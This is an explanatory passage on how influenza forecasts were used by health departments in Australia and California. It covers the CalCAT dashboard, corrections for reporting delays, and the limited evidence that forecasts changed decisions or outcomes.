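*Epidemic forecasts as a tool for public health* (2017) describes how regular meetings changed flu forecasts in Melbourne. During the 2015 season, researchers presented their forecasts each week to the health department's surveillance staff. Laboratories reported a record number of cases that year, far more than the season's severity would explain, and the department fell behind in processing them. The latest counts were therefore too low, and so were the forecasts based on them. The forecasts became more accurate after the researchers allowed for the delays and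 the increase in reporting.

Moss, Zarebski and colleagues extended the collaboration to Sydney and three places in Queensland in 2016 and 2017, as they report in *Anatomy of a seasonal influenza epidemic forecast* (2019). Every Thursday from April to November, the lead modeler emailed forecasts to health department staff and asked whether they seemed plausible and useful. The researchers also began correcting for late reports automatically. If the previous week's count had risen by 50 since it was first published, they assumed the current week's count might rise by up to 50 too. In one week in Sydney, the first count was 838 cases, the correction allowed for up to 1,238, and the final count was 1,191.

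The 2017 season was so large that observed case numbers fell outside the range the model allowed. The model assumed that a fixed share of infected people would get tested and appear in the counts. If more people than usual get tested, such a model overestimates infections, so its pool of people who can still catch flu shrinks too quickly and it predicts the wrong peak. Drawing on discussions with health department staff, the researchers quadrupled the assumed share. This change, made only two to five weeks before the peak, greatly improved predictions of the peak's timing, but forecasts of its height were still too low in every city.

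The Australian studies show that officials can improve forecasts, because they know things about testing and reporting that a modeler can't see in the counts. Moss and colleagues don't report that any official acted differently because of a forecast.

### California's CalCAT

The longest-running arrangement of this kind in the United States may be the California Communicable diseases Assessment Tool (CalCAT), a public website that the state health department launched for COVID-19 in June 2020. It collects forecasts for the state, its regions and its counties and combines them into an ensemble. Thakur, White and colleagues (2025) write in *Keeping a modeling-driven public health dashboard relevant* that the department added flu in fall 2022. Its modelers correspond with FluSight's organizers and submit California forecasts to FluSight.

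The modelers discuss the results with local health departments at "open house" meetings. More than a third of California's 61 local health jurisdictions attended regularly, and more than half attended at least occasionally, even after the COVID-19 emergency ended. The meetings were weekly at the height of the pandemic, then every two weeks, and are now monthly (Linton and León, 2026, *CalCAT*). Attendance shows continuing interest, which a count of website visits cannot, but officials may also come for training and news from other counties.

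Thakur and colleagues survey their site's users twice a year. In response, they have added diseases and reconsidered whether to forecast hospital admissions or the number of patients in the hospital, a choice that also arose in England. Users disagreed about what they wanted, but state leaders consistently preferred one ensemble to a display of many models. The team tried elaborate ways of combining forecasts, but the median usually did better and was easier to explain.

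Keeping the site useful takes staff time that many states don't have. The team has varied from four to ten people. They check results before publication, partly because an outside model can keep updating automatically after its results become obviously wrong. Other states can use the published code, but they would still need staff to check results and run the meetings.

The California team added health economics to its work in 2025 and decision quality in 2026. Health economics could supply the costs of preparing and of being unprepared, for which most evaluations of flu forecasts have had to use invented figures. Decision quality, a term from decision analysis, means judging a choice by what people knew and how they reasoned when they made it. By this standard, a hospital that opens a surge ward when the risk of a shortage is 40% hasn't necessarily made a mistake if the patients don't come.

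### Changed decisions and measured effects

These surveys and collaborations provide much less evidence that flu forecasts changed decisions than that people knew about or used them. In the most specific case, a respondent in 2015 said that Columbia's forecasts had changed public communications and influenced a facility's preparations. This is one person's recollection, with no record of the original plan. Lutz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no quantifiable data existed on how users applied forecast results. The ASTHO survey has since measured how many agencies use forecasts, but not how many decisions the forecasts changed.

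California has stronger examples for COVID-19. The state used CalCAT's projections of intensive care capacity to support regional stay-at-home orders in the winter of 2020–21. Both California accounts describe this as a direct impact on decision-making, though staff at the department that runs the tool wrote them. Officials were also watching hospitals fill up, and might have issued the same orders without the projections. Neither account gives a comparable example for flu.

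Public documents may not show all the influence that forecasts have on decisions. One agency told ASTHO that its staff often discussed models internally but seldom cited them to justify a decision. A researcher who searched only press releases and official plans would therefore miss some cases in which forecasts influenced a decision. Relying on interviews might produce an overcount, since people can easily remember a forecast as more important than it was.

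A department could get better evidence by keeping a simple log. Each week, staff would write down what they planned to do about beds, antivirals or public messages before opening the forecast, and their final decision after reading it. If the forecast changed three decisions in a 26-week season, staff could check afterward whether those changes had helped and whether the forecast should have changed any of the other 23.

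None of these studies measured the effect of flu forecasts on health or costs, which would require comparing places or times with and without forecasts. Such a study would have to be large. Suppose forecasts cut a hospital's winter spending on agency staff by 5%, while spending at otherwise similar hospitals varies with a standard deviation of 20%. Researchers would need about 250 hospitals with forecasts and 250 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need fewer if they compared each hospital with its own earlier winters, but flu varies so much from year to year that they would still need a comparison group in the same winter.
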